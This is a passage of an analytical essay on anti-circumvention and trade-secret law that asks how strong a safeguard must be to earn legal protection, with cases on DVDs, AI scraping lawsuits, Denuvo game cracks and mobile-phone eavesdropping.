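The court relied on what had happened since 1999. Neowin's technology news report *Finland* quotes the court's finding that people could easily get dozens of programs that circumvented CSS, some of them free, and that some operating systems came with one installed. The European directive supports this reading better than the American statute does, because the directive calls a measure effective only if it "achieves the protection objective". In Intellectual Property Watch's *Case Could Signal Weakening Of Digital Rights Management In Europe* (2007), a spokesman for the body that licenses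 CSS replied that American courts had found CSS effective.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the ruling a year later. According to *Finish CSS decision overturned* (2008), a report by the digital-rights group EDRi based on Välimäki's blog, the court said that circumventing a mere access control would have been lawful, but held that CSS was a full copy-protection system. Välimäki disagreed with this description of CSS. By his account of the ruling, the kind of safeguard mattered more than its strength, and the result was nearly the reverse of the American ban on the act of circumvention, which covers only access controls.

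The District Court's test would have given owners a reason to replace a broken scheme, which Kaplan's does not, but it had two serious faults. The studios could not change the encryption on discs they had already sold, so they would have lost protection for those discs whatever they did next. The court also measured effectiveness by how widely circumvention tools had spread, so people could have ended the ban on supplying those tools by breaking it often enough.

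### Scraping the web

Scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, has revived the question of what counts as an effective safeguard. Chambers counted more than twenty lawsuits by May 2026 over the scraping of YouTube videos and other web data. Many of the defendants used the material to train AI models.

Authors Alliance, which supports broad rights to reuse copyrighted work, offers a reason for the wave of lawsuits in *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201*. In its view, copyright owners are looking for other claims because courts are becoming more willing to treat AI training as fair use, meaning copying that needs no permission. A claim under section 1201 may succeed even if the copying itself was lawful.

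Robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors may read, is the clearest example so far of a safeguard that failed to win protection. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, claimed that OpenAI had circumvented these files when its scraping program ignored them. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). The judge wrote that a robots.txt file no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, and that ignoring a request isn't circumvention.

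Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused to let Ziff Davis add new allegations, including that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its program to disregard the files after employees found that obeying them hindered their work. Such a file stops a program only if the program's maker chooses to obey it, and the maker's intentions don't change that. A court had reached a different result in 2007, but in that case an internet archive obeyed the file and kept users away from the pages.

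In the robots.txt rulings, the threshold works as the model predicts. A publisher that wants the protection of section 1201 now has to replace robots.txt with something that blocks scrapers, but the rulings don't show how well the replacement must work.

YouTube's safeguard is harder to classify. Anyone can watch the videos for free, but YouTube disguises the separate address of each video file with a "rolling cipher", a scrambling method that changes from time to time. Free programs can still download the files. Suno, a company whose AI system generates music, disclosed in the record companies' lawsuit against it that it had used such programs to obtain training recordings.

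Suno argued that everyone already has access to the recordings, so the cipher is only a copy control and the ban on the act of circumvention doesn't cover it. On 18 August 2026 Saylor allowed the record companies to add the claim. He reasoned that if Suno were right, encryption on a film disc would stop being an access control as soon as the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. *Lexmark* didn't help Suno either, because nobody had suggested an easy way to reach the recordings except through YouTube's player. Saylor left open how the cipher and the download programs work. If the programs turn out to use the authorised process, Suno would have circumvented nothing.

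Courts in California and New York had already let similar claims proceed. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in California ruled for a YouTube creator whose videos others had reposted. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes her finding that he had adequately alleged that the cipher and other measures "effectively control access to his videos". In April a New York court considered the record companies' claim against Uncharted Labs, which makes the music generator Udio. *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the companies had to allege plausibly that the cipher was an access control and that Uncharted had circumvented it. Chambers lists the case among those in which the allegations were sufficient.

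McCarthy (2026) responded sharply to the January ruling in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*. He points out that websites now deliver almost everything through some mixture of encryption, changing addresses and limits on automated visitors. If all of that counts as an access control, a website gets section 1201 protection for technology it would have used anyway. He mostly worries that platforms will control what people do with public material, but the situation he describes is also the "any lock" row of the model, in which legal protection gives the owner no reason to build a stronger safeguard.

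A further problem is that a safeguard may block automated visitors but let people through. To keep scrapers away from its search results, Google uses SearchGuard, which sets tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Reddit, a discussion site whose posts appear in those results, sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping service, and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used the service. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court largely refused to dismiss the claims and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses face recognition to open only for residents.

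Google did worse with its own lawsuit against SerpApi. A California court dismissed it in July 2026, although Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201*, a collection of blog posts, that Google may file it again. According to Loeb & Loeb, Google had not given enough facts about its licences from copyright owners, whereas Reddit had described the terms of its agreement with Google in detail. The dismissal was not based on any weakness in SearchGuard.

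Creators sued Apple for scraping YouTube videos to train AI models. Eslinger (2026), in *Apple Says YouTube's Bad Protections Doom AI Scraping Suit*, reports that Apple told the court on 1 October that YouTube's controls fell outside the DMCA because they were "ineffective". MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the case proceed the following week. According to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*, he reasoned that YouTube's measures restrict access to its platform and streaming technology, and that reaching the videos in another way can circumvent them.

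Judges have allowed similar suits against Snap and ByteDance to proceed. Atkins (2026) reports in *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* that the creators suing ByteDance plausibly alleged that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. Suits against Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon are pending.

All these rulings in favour of copyright owners came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so none of them establishes that the cipher is an access control. The Second Circuit, which upheld the order against Corley, may settle the point in an appeal by Yout, a service for downloading YouTube videos and music. Yout sued the record industry's trade association for a declaration that its software was lawful, and Underhill (2022), in *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. et al*, dismissed the suit. Chambers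 lists the grounds for that ruling without criticising them. They included the absence of a download button on YouTube's page. The appeal was still undecided in May 2026.

The scraping cases also show that the party suing may not be the one who can strengthen the safeguard. The record companies and creators who are suing didn't design the rolling cipher, and Reddit didn't design SearchGuard. Google chose how strong to make both, and it loses only part of what copyright owners lose when someone scrapes their work. If courts refused to protect a weak cipher, the copyright owners would lose their claim, and they could get a stronger cipher only by persuading Google to build one.

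In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, defence lawyers Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026) argue that some plaintiffs face another obstacle, because unauthorised access alone is too abstract an injury for a federal court to hear the case. Reddit overcame this objection, partly because it plausibly claimed to have lost licensing income from Perplexity. Such a rule would limit the law to plaintiffs with real losses, but it would not make anyone's safeguard stronger.

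### Reasonable measures for trade secrets

Trade-secret law in the United States and the European Union explicitly requires a holder to take reasonable steps to keep information secret for it to count as a trade secret. A company that posts a formula on its public website has no trade-secret claim against competitors who read it there.

The best-known decision on how much care is enough is *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970). DuPont was building a plant in Texas to make methanol by a secret process. Before the roof was on, two photographers hired by someone they would not name took pictures of the site from an aeroplane. They had not trespassed or broken a contract, and argued that they had done nothing wrong.

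The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit let DuPont's claim proceed. It refused to make DuPont build an enormously expensive temporary roof over the whole site to stop something the photographers should not have been doing. The court was willing to require reasonable precautions, but called an "impenetrable fortress" an unreasonable requirement.

This legal reasoning matches Shavell's argument about wasteful precautions. If the law punishes spying from the air, companies don't have to build roofs they have no other use for. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court similarly expected that without trade-secret law, companies would spend more on security and share their discoveries with fewer employees and business partners, which would slow research.

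The court in the DuPont case wanted the law to replace only the most expensive safeguards, and left companies responsible for cheap precautions such as fences, locked cabinets and confidentiality agreements. A judge in a trade-secret case can hold a company's failure to take an easy precaution against it. The American copyright rule treats cost differently, and Kaplan did not consider whether better encryption would have been cheap for the studios.

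Trade-secret owners would probably take most of those precautions anyway, since they bear nearly all of the loss when a competitor learns a secret. The threshold changes behaviour more when a business holds information whose disclosure mainly hurts someone else.

### Specially secured data in Germany

Section 202a of the German criminal code punishes people who obtain data that are not meant for them, but only if the data are specially secured against unauthorised access and the offender overcomes that security. The basic British offence of computer intrusion has no such condition.

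The condition has sometimes mattered. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that criminals who read the data on the magnetic strips of bank cards had not committed this offence. The strip was not encrypted and an ordinary card reader could read it, so they had overcome no security. Other laws still covered forging cards.

A more recent case shows how weak a safeguard can be and still be protected by law. Modern Solution, a German company, supplied software that connected small online shops to large marketplaces. In 2021 a freelance programmer investigating a fault for one of its customers found that the software contained a password to a database on Modern Solution's server. The database held information about around 700,000 shoppers at many other businesses. The flaw became public, and prosecutors charged the programmer under section 202a.

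The local court in Jülich at first refused to try the programmer because it did not consider the data specially secured. In 2023 the regional court in Aachen reversed that decision and treated the password as sufficient. The Jülich court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and the Aachen court upheld the conviction that November.

Together, the two cases put the German threshold close to the American one. The bank-card data was unencrypted and had no protection, while Modern Solution's database was protected by a password that the company had distributed with its software. A company in that position gains no further protection under section 202a by storing the password more carefully. The shoppers, whose data was at risk, had no say in where it was kept.

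### Can courts judge strength?

Thresholds are this low partly because higher ones are hard to apply. Most judges lack the training to assess how strong a safeguard is, and even engineers disagree about it. By the time of a trial, someone has already got past the safeguard, so it looks weaker than it did when the owner chose it.

In the invented model, if hindsight leads courts to refuse protection to any safeguard that someone has broken, the penalty never applies. An owner who bears 30% of the loss then chooses a robustness of 0.41, the same as with no law. If courts instead decide at random, giving every safeguard an even chance of protection, the expected penalty is 0.25 however strong the safeguard is. The same owner cuts robustness to 0.16, and 67% of people still circumvent.

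Ordinary mistakes are much less harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and courts misjudge a safeguard's strength by up to 0.2 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The owner builds to 0.87, slightly above the threshold, to be safer, and 30% of people circumvent. If the errors are twice as large, the owner builds to 0.70 and 41% circumvent, which is still well below 67%. So courts don't need to measure strength accurately, as long as a stronger safeguard is more likely to be protected.

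Courts can also avoid the worst of the hindsight problem by asking questions that could have been answered before the attack. Anyone could have checked, before the lawsuits, whether a robots.txt file blocks anything or whether a printer's software can be read without passing the check. In the DuPont case, the court considered what a roof would have cost during construction and didn't treat the photographs as proof that DuPont had been careless. The Helsinki District Court instead relied on tools that had appeared after the studios adopted CSS.

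The date as of which a court judges a safeguard matters more when the technology ages quickly. Chambers gives the example of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. A California court protected them in 2007, when programs could not solve them, but AI systems can now solve them more readily. If courts judge a CAPTCHA as of the day the website installed it, the website never has to replace it to keep its protection. If they judge it as of the day someone got past it, the website can suddenly lose protection because of an invention it could not have anticipated. A fairer rule would give owners a reasonable time to respond once they know, or should know, that a safeguard no longer works.

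Even a well-chosen threshold has drawbacks that the "any lock" rule avoids. Each defendant would have a reason to argue that the safeguard was too weak, as Apple has already done, and both sides would need expert witnesses. The trial would also reveal the safeguard's weaknesses to the public. Avoiding these problems is probably the greatest practical advantage of Kaplan's reading. In the model, however, most of the harm from that reading falls on the people who share the loss with the owner.

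## What happened to copy protection after circumvention was banned?

The bans could have changed how much owners spent on copy protection or how hard their products were to circumvent. Either change would show that the bans affected the strength of protection only if they caused it, rather than something else that happened at the same time. Companies rarely publish what they spend on copy protection, so most of the evidence is about the products.

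Comparing products from before and after 1998 isn't enough to show the law's effect, because the DMCA arrived just as fast home internet connections, cheap disc burners and file-sharing programs made copying much easier. An owner who strengthened a safeguard in 2003 could have been responding to any of these changes.

Countries adopted their bans at different times, so a researcher could in principle make a better comparison by checking whether safeguards became weaker or stronger as each ban took effect. Hinze notes that Britain gave copy protection some legal support before the 1996 treaty. The United States followed in 1998, EU members had until December 2002 to adopt theirs, and Canada had no general ban until 2012.

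Comparing countries with and without a ban is difficult because owners design most safeguards for the world market. A film disc bought in Toronto in 2005 had the same encryption as one bought in Chicago, although only the American buyer faced a ban on breaking it. If the American law had made the studios careless, Canadian discs would have been just as weak, and the comparison would have shown no effect. The comparison would work better for safeguards that differ between countries, such as those of national pay-television companies.

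Comparing industries under the same law shows how much other factors influence an owner's choice, though it can't isolate the law's effect.

### Film discs

The studios could not replace CSS on DVDs because every player in people's homes was built for it, and a disc with a new scheme would not have played. When DeCSS appeared in 1999, they sued the people who spread it and kept selling discs with the same encryption.

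The studios had more freedom with the next format, Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2006. Its discs used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), designed by a group of studios and technology companies. AACS has stronger encryption than CSS and replaceable keys. If someone extracts the keys from a player, the studios can issue new discs that those keys won't open, and the player then needs an update to play them. Keys leaked within about a year of the launch, and the body that licenses AACS cancelled the first of them in spring 2007.

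Nobody knew how much the studios were losing to copied discs. *The Management of Digital Rights in Pay TV* (Cowie and Kapur, 2005) compares two estimates from 2004. One implies that piracy cost the film industry about $3.6 billion a year worldwide, and the other is $6 billion to $7.5 billion in lost profits.

Blu-ray is evidence against the prediction that legal protection makes owners settle for weak safeguards. The DMCA was in force the whole time the studios and their partners were designing AACS, yet they paid for a scheme that was stronger than CSS and more work to run, most likely because CSS had failed. They might have built something even stronger without the law to fall back on.

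DVDs fit the prediction better. Chang (2005), in *Does Lessig’s Criticism of Digital Rights Management Target One Technology*, argues that copy protection gives the information industries more control than the technology alone could, mainly because anti-circumvention law backs it up. The studios got years of use out of a broken safeguard. The ban on circumvention tools kept large companies from selling DVD-copying programs, although Hinze notes that non-commercial sources still offered them online.

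Chang's evidence that the technology is imperfect comes from cases in which people circumvented it. Those cases show that the safeguards had flaws, but not that owners would have fixed the flaws if the law had given them less protection. The studios chose CSS before the DMCA existed, and afterwards the players already in people's homes would have prevented the studios from changing it under any law.

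### The companies that make the players

Film studios don't make most of the players, so a film is only as well protected as the weakest player on the market. According to the appeals court in Corley's case, the keys used in DeCSS came from a licensed player program for personal computers.

Without outside pressure, a manufacturer has little reason to protect the keys in its players. Tamper-resistant parts cost money and buyers don't want them, while the studios bear the loss if someone extracts the keys.

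Burk (2005), in *Legal and technical standards in digital rights management technology*, describes a similar problem with a device that stops a car from starting until the driver fastens the seatbelt. The device would make driving safer but raise the car's price, and both manufacturers and buyers may be unwilling to pay for a benefit that seems remote to them. The state can require the device, or make manufacturers or drivers liable for injuries so that they have a reason to want it. Burk notes that law and design often complement each other in such cases.

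The studios use private licences to get an effect similar to a statutory robustness duty. A manufacturer that wants the keys for CSS or AACS has to sign a contract that limits what a player may do with a film, such as which kinds of output it can send the picture to. The contract also includes robustness rules, which set how hard the player must be to alter. These rules typically require a product to withstand ordinary hand tools and widely available software, and to be difficult to defeat even with professional laboratory equipment. A manufacturer that breaks the rules may have to pay damages and can lose its keys.

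Manufacturers sign licences partly because of the ban on circumvention tools. Buying a disc doesn't give anyone permission to decrypt it, so a company that builds a player without a licence could be sued for selling a circumvention tool, even if its customers only want to watch films they have bought.

A made-up example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose tamper resistance adds $2 to the cost of a player, and buyers would pay $5 more for a player that can also copy discs. A manufacturer that ignores the licence gains $7 on each player. But under the DMCA, a court can award at least $200 for each illegal device, so even a 5% chance of having to pay costs the manufacturer an average of at least $10 a player, which makes signing the licence cheaper. The expected penalty is close to nothing for most individuals, but it can be large for a company that is easy to find and has money to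 pay.

Studios can also use the licence and the ban together. RealNetworks, a software company with a CSS licence, sold a program that copied DVDs to a computer's hard drive. In 2009 a federal court in California stopped the sales after finding that the program probably violated the DMCA and went beyond what the licence allowed.

In this way, a ban on circumvention tools can make products more tamper-resistant without the copyright owner paying for it directly. The ban has this effect because manufacturers bear almost none of the loss from copying, so they would otherwise provide almost no tamper resistance.

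Manufacturers have reasons besides the DMCA to sign licenses. The studios were already licensing CSS before Congress passed the act, but the ban became much more important once DeCSS had made the scheme's secrets public. The act also lets licensors decide what the robustness rules require, which can be a great deal of tamper resistance or very little.

The licence also gives the studios power over things other than piracy. Cowie and Kapur note that CSS lets the studios divide the world into regions, so that a disc from one won't play on a machine from another. Robustness rules are also nearly impossible for open-source players to meet, because anyone can change their code. Burk examines how legal protection for a shared technical standard affects competition. Harm to competition is the main drawback of increasing robustness this way.

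### Music

The record companies had the same legal protection as the film studios, but they gave up copy protection on downloads between 2007 and 2009.

They did so despite serious losses. Chang cites an estimate that free file-sharing services offered about 500 million pirated music files in 2002. Cowie and Kapur describe a small experiment by the economists Rob and Waldfogel, in which students spent about a fifth less on CDs when free downloads were available ($100 each, compared with $126 without them).

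The music industry first tried to build a stronger system. Chang explains that the Secure Digital Music Initiative was a response to the success of MP3, a format with no copy protection. The initiative aimed to create a secure format and players that would reject unlicensed files, but it never produced a system that people used. Some labels then added protection to CDs. In 2005 Sony BMG had to recall millions of discs because they installed hidden software that left customers' computers open to attack.

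Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, sold protected downloads, while the record companies still sold the same songs on ordinary CDs that anyone could copy. In February 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, wrote that people had bought fewer than 2 billion protected songs online in 2006 and more than 20 billion unprotected songs on CD. Even strong protection on downloads could therefore do little to keep songs off file-sharing services. EMI agreed to sell unprotected downloads that April, and by early 2009 all the major labels had done the same.

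Competition between shops also mattered. The iPod was the only portable player that could play Apple's protected songs, and it couldn't play protected songs from rival shops. By dropping protection, the labels could sell to iPod owners through Amazon and other shops, which made them less dependent on Apple.

Vernik, Purohit and Desai (2011) show in a theoretical model that selling music without copy protection can be a sensible choice. It may reduce piracy, because restrictions make the legal product worse for paying customers. They also find that copyright owners don't always gain from making music harder to copy, and that less piracy doesn't guarantee more profit. Favale (2014), in *Death and Resurrection of Copyright Between Law and Technology*, argues that owners should not use copy protection at all if it can't leave room for lawful uses at a reasonable cost. She sees the move to unprotected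 music as apparent support for that view, although the labels' commercial reasons are enough to explain the move.

Software companies had made a similar choice before the 1996 treaty. According to Hinze, they used copy protection widely for a time, then largely abandoned it because customers disliked it and it didn't prevent infringement. The record companies gave it up while the DMCA was in force. A ban on circumvention evidently can't make copy protection worth having if the protection annoys customers and the same work is easy to get elsewhere.

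### Consoles and pay television

Copy protection got stronger on games consoles, unlike in music. Console makers control the machine, the format of the games and usually the online service, so they don't have to compete with an unprotected version of their own product. They also earn a fee on each game that other companies sell for the console, so both they and the game publishers lose money when people play pirated games.

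Since the 1990s, console makers have made each generation harder to alter. Newer machines check that software is genuine before running it, receive security updates over the internet and can lose access to online play if their owners modify them. Cowie and Kapur point out that this protection also stops people from using a console as an ordinary computer, so piracy isn't the only reason to invest in it.

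The same companies have also gone to court. Sony sued the hacker George Hotz in 2011 after he published information that let people run unauthorised software on the PlayStation 3. In 2022 an American court sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for his part in a group that sold devices for playing pirated games, including on Nintendo's consoles. Nintendo had already changed the chip in its Switch console to remove a flaw that a software update couldn't fix. Legal action hadn't removed the need for the new chip, which protected only the consoles that Nintendo had yet to sell.

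Australia offers a small test of whether the law made a difference. In October 2005 its highest court ruled that chips that bypassed the original PlayStation's disc check did not break the country's anti-circumvention law. Australia changed the law soon afterwards. Sony sold much the same machine there as elsewhere, which again suggests that a ruling in one country has little effect on a product designed for many countries.

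Pay-television decoders traditionally contained a smart card, a plastic card with a chip that helped to unlock the channels. The cards were easy to replace, so when pirates learned to copy or alter them, the company could send every subscriber a new one. DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, went through several generations of cards in its first decade. In January 2001 it broadcast a signal that disabled large numbers of pirate cards, and over the next few years it sued thousands of people who had bought equipment for altering cards.

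Broadcasters bear most, but not necessarily all, of the loss from pirate viewing. Cowie and Kapur give the example of a channel that can charge advertisers more if it can show that extra people are watching without paying. Federal law had prohibited unauthorised satellite decoders since the 1980s, so DirecTV had legal protection from the start, but it still kept replacing its cards.

Cowie and Kapur suggest that, in general, owners of less valuable material may rely on the law alone, while owners of more valuable material may add technical protection. They offer this explanation without measuring it, but it is consistent with the four industries if value means the sales that a stronger safeguard would save.

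| Industry | Who bore most of the loss | What owners did under the ban | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film discs | Studios | Kept CSS on DVDs, but gave Blu-ray stronger encryption and renewable keys | Old players could not read a new scheme, and CSS had failed |
| Music downloads | Record companies | Dropped copy protection | CDs had none, and Apple's dominance worried the labels |
| Consoles | Console makers and game publishers | Strengthened each generation and sued suppliers of tools | People had got past earlier consoles |
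| Pay television | Broadcasters | Replaced smart cards and sued buyers of pirate equipment | Pirates had copied or altered earlier cards |

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Personal computer (PC) games are the best place to measure how many sales a stronger safeguard saves. PC publishers don't control the machines their games run on, so many buy protection from Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. Its Anti-Tamper software makes a game's copy checks harder to remove. According to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*, Denuvo introduced the software in 2014 to protect the football game FIFA 15.

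William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated what this protection is worth. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that he examined 86 games with Denuvo that went on sale on Steam, the leading online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some of these games were "cracked", meaning someone released a version without working protection.

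Volckmann estimated the sales lost to piracy by relying on what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage quoted by TweakTown. One game may lose its protection in a week and a similar one in three months, partly by luck, so the difference in their sales gives an estimate of the sales lost to the earlier crack. Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because pirates may prefer popular games. Publishers seldom release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann used Steam reviews and player numbers as a substitute, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

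Slashdot reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%. According to heise online's *Games*, a crack after twelve weeks made almost no difference, because the game had already earned most of its revenue by then.

News reports differ on the average loss. Heise online and HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* both give a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, while Slashdot gives an average of 19%. Heise online describes its figures as losses during the first twelve weeks, but HotHardware describes the same figures as a share of total revenue. The week-to-week decline is more useful here than any of these averages.

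A hypothetical game that would earn $40 million if it were never cracked would lose about $8 million to a crack in the first week, but about $2 million to one after six weeks. Protection that lasts six weeks is therefore worth about $6 million. Another six weeks would add at most $2 million, and any time after that would add almost nothing. A publisher therefore has a strong reason to buy protection that lasts for weeks, but very little reason to buy protection that lasts for years.

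This also explains why publishers pay for protection that they expect someone to break. A new game sells so quickly that a break that opens it to everyone does much less damage if it comes late. The earlier model, in which the threat of such a break can leave an owner with no reason to build any protection, does not account for timing.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The timing of a crack isn't entirely random, because crackers choose which games to work on and some versions of Denuvo are stronger than others. If crackers tend to start with the best-selling games, the study understates the loss. Reviews and player numbers may not follow sales exactly. The sample ends in 2022, before new methods made cracks much faster.

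All 86 games used Denuvo, so comparing them can't show what using it costs a publisher, including Denuvo's fee and any sales lost to customers who stay away. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research suggesting that games with Denuvo get lower ratings than games without it. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks "with minimal losses" and might win back some people who dislike it.

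Every game in the study came out long after the DMCA took effect, so Volckmann measured what robust copy protection is worth to an owner who already has legal protection. If the law had kept cracked games out of circulation, an early crack would have cost publishers very little. Instead, it cost them a fifth of their revenue, which shows that the ban leaves them with a strong reason to pay for robust protection.

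Volckmann's figures don't show whether that reason would be stronger or weaker without a ban. If companies could sell cracks openly, more people would use them, and each week of delay would save more sales. But more companies would also work on cracks, and the delay might become too short to be worth buying.

The students in Rob and Waldfogel's experiment also cut their spending by about a fifth. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that record companies' reason for abandoning copy protection wasn't that they had less to lose than game publishers. Copy protection can keep a new game off pirate sites for a few crucial weeks, but it couldn't do that for a song the record company was also selling on CD.

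### Denuvo in 2026

In early 2026 the weeks that pirates had previously had to wait for games protected by Denuvo largely disappeared. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that pirates were playing Resident Evil Requiem within hours of its release, and that a new kind of bypass soon unlocked a series of other games. Later in the year Maruccia reported that people could get every known PC game with Denuvo for free, except a few virtual-reality titles that still lacked a proper crack.

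Irdeto's first response was technical. In March it told TorrentFreak that it was already working on stronger versions for the games affected.

Six months later, on 14 September, Denuvo sued "voices38", an unidentified person or group, in a federal court in California for circumventing its protection on 26 games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, believes this is the first time the company has sued a cracker in an American court. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it can't sue for infringement. It relies instead on the rule that anyone injured by circumvention can sue, and argues that cracks damage its business selling protection to publishers. The plaintiffs in the scraping cases often had no control over the safeguard, but Denuvo can strengthen its own and will lose customers if it doesn't.

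VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo wants damages and an order covering past, present and future games. The hacker, Voices38, replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal".

Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 seems to have deterred some people. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) says that the group known for the new bypasses has reportedly shut down after a member mentioned the risk of legal action, although Denuvo hadn't named the group as a defendant. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *无视 Denuvo 起诉，voices38 攻破又一款 D 加密游戏《Atomfall》*, says that voices38 released nothing for about a month and then returned on 7 October with a version of the game Atomfall.

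Denuvo first has to find out who voices38 is. Frank (2026) reports in *Denuvo gegen Voices38* that the company cut its requests for data from 46 to nine after criticism of the first version. The court approved the revised requests, and more cracks followed. Van der Sar reports in *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker ‘voices38’* that the games industry's trade body has also asked the U.S. government to put voices38 on its list of notorious foreign piracy markets.

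The trade body estimates that piracy cost the industry more than €1 billion between March and August 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Denuvo, l’ESA vuole il cracker voices38 nella lista nera USA*, the trade body counted 15.4 million users of file-sharing networks and assumed that each would otherwise have bought a game for about €65. Many of them would have bought nothing, so the figure is a poor guide to what stronger protection would be worth.

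Denuvo kept working on its copy protection after it went to court. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, reports in *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11* that an updated version in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*, released in October, at first resisted the usual bypass. An improved bypass appeared at the end of the month, and reports of a full crack followed in November. The site adds that Microsoft plans to launch a feature in 2027 that will let programs check a computer's security settings before they run, which could help Denuvo, although Denuvo hasn't said it will use the feature.

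In 2026, after its product had failed publicly, Denuvo sued and adopted stronger technology within a few months of each other. Its customers' losses most likely led to both, and nothing in the order of events suggests that suing made the company put less effort into its technology.

Publishers still use Denuvo in major new games, including Galactic Racer and Ace Combat 8, according to IT之家. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reports that voices38 cracked that game less than a month after its PC release. By then it had sold more than 4 million copies, but that total includes console sales, which a PC crack doesn't affect, so it can't show how many sales were lost to the crack. If Volckmann's estimates still hold, a few weeks of protection would have saved the publisher a good part of the sales it would have lost to a crack on the first day.

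## What happens when the harm falls on people other than the safeguard's owner?

When people got past the safeguards on films, console games and satellite channels, most of the loss fell on the companies that had chosen those safeguards. Phone companies, carmakers and engine makers also decide how strong to make their safeguards, but other people suffer most of the harm when the safeguards fail. An eavesdropper invades a caller's privacy, a thief takes a driver's car, and a truck without its pollution controls harms whoever breathes the exhaust.

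In the invented model, an owner who bears a tenth of the loss builds no robustness even without a law, because each unit costs 20 and saves the owner less than 10. A law with an expected penalty of 0.5 then cuts circumvention from 100% to 61%. It can't reduce this owner's spending on robustness, which was already zero.

This owner wouldn't meet even a low protection threshold. A robustness duty gives the owner a different reason to act by penalizing weak safeguards. The table shows what happens if the duty requires robustness of 0.8 and the owner complies.

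| Law | Robustness | Share who circumvent | Cost of robustness | Loss to everyone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0 | 61% | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Duty of 0.8 | 0.8 | 45% | 16 | 45 | 61 |
| Both | 0.8 | 27% | 16 | 27 | 43 |

The penalty alone does as well as the duty alone only because of the numbers chosen, and the totals leave out the cost of enforcement. With both laws in force, obeying the duty costs the owner about 13 more than ignoring it, so the owner will obey only if breaking the duty is likely to cost more than that.

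### Listening to analogue phone calls

The first American mobile phone networks, which opened in 1983, sent calls as unencrypted radio signals. Anyone could listen with a scanner (a radio that searches through many frequencies) that covered the cellular band. *CONGRESS FINDS EVERYONE HAS THEIR OWN IDEAS ON EAVESDROPPING* (Gregson, 1997) describes two legal responses. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to intentionally intercept wireless calls and disclose their contents. In 1992 it banned scanners that could receive the cellular band or that users could readily alter to do so. Violators faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

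Listening to these calls wasn't circumvention in the strict sense, because the calls had no safeguard to get past. Interception laws usually cover unencrypted calls too, so phone companies didn't need even the token safeguard that copyright law requires.

The 1992 law created a safeguard in the scanner by requiring manufacturers to leave out the cellular band and make it hard for users to add it back. This was a form of robustness duty, and Congress placed it on scanner manufacturers instead of the companies that carried the calls.

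The duty had a large gap. By 1997, according to Gregson, several hundred thousand of the 10 to 20 million scanners in the United States could receive cellular calls after modification. One dealer, Bob Grove, sold legal scanners by mail and offered to modify them as a separate service, which he said was lawful.

Cellular privacy became an urgent subject in Washington after a Florida couple with a scanner overheard Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, discussing strategy with other Republican leaders. The couple later pleaded guilty and paid fines of $500 each. A House subcommittee held a hearing on cellular privacy in February 1997 (House Commerce Committee, *Cellular privacy: is anyone listening? you betcha!*, 1997).

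Lawmakers at the hearing criticized the government for failing to enforce the bans. They also pressed Thomas Wheeler, president of the phone companies' trade association, to explain why the industry had not encrypted analogue calls. Wheeler called the law and its enforcement inadequate. Grove replied that only technology could make calls private, and that the industry had promised an inexpensive, effective form of it years earlier. Grove had a business to defend, but several lawmakers shared his concern.

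Congress mostly tried to restrict scanners. RCFP (1997), a press-freedom group, reported on a bill that would have banned scanners able to receive a much wider range of frequencies and made it a crime merely to listen to a signal meant for someone else. Two years later, the House debated another bill to make scanners harder to alter (Congressional Record, 1999). That same year, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tightened its rules for scanner makers, requiring them to build radios that would probably stop working if someone tried to modify them.

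### Did the ban replace encryption?

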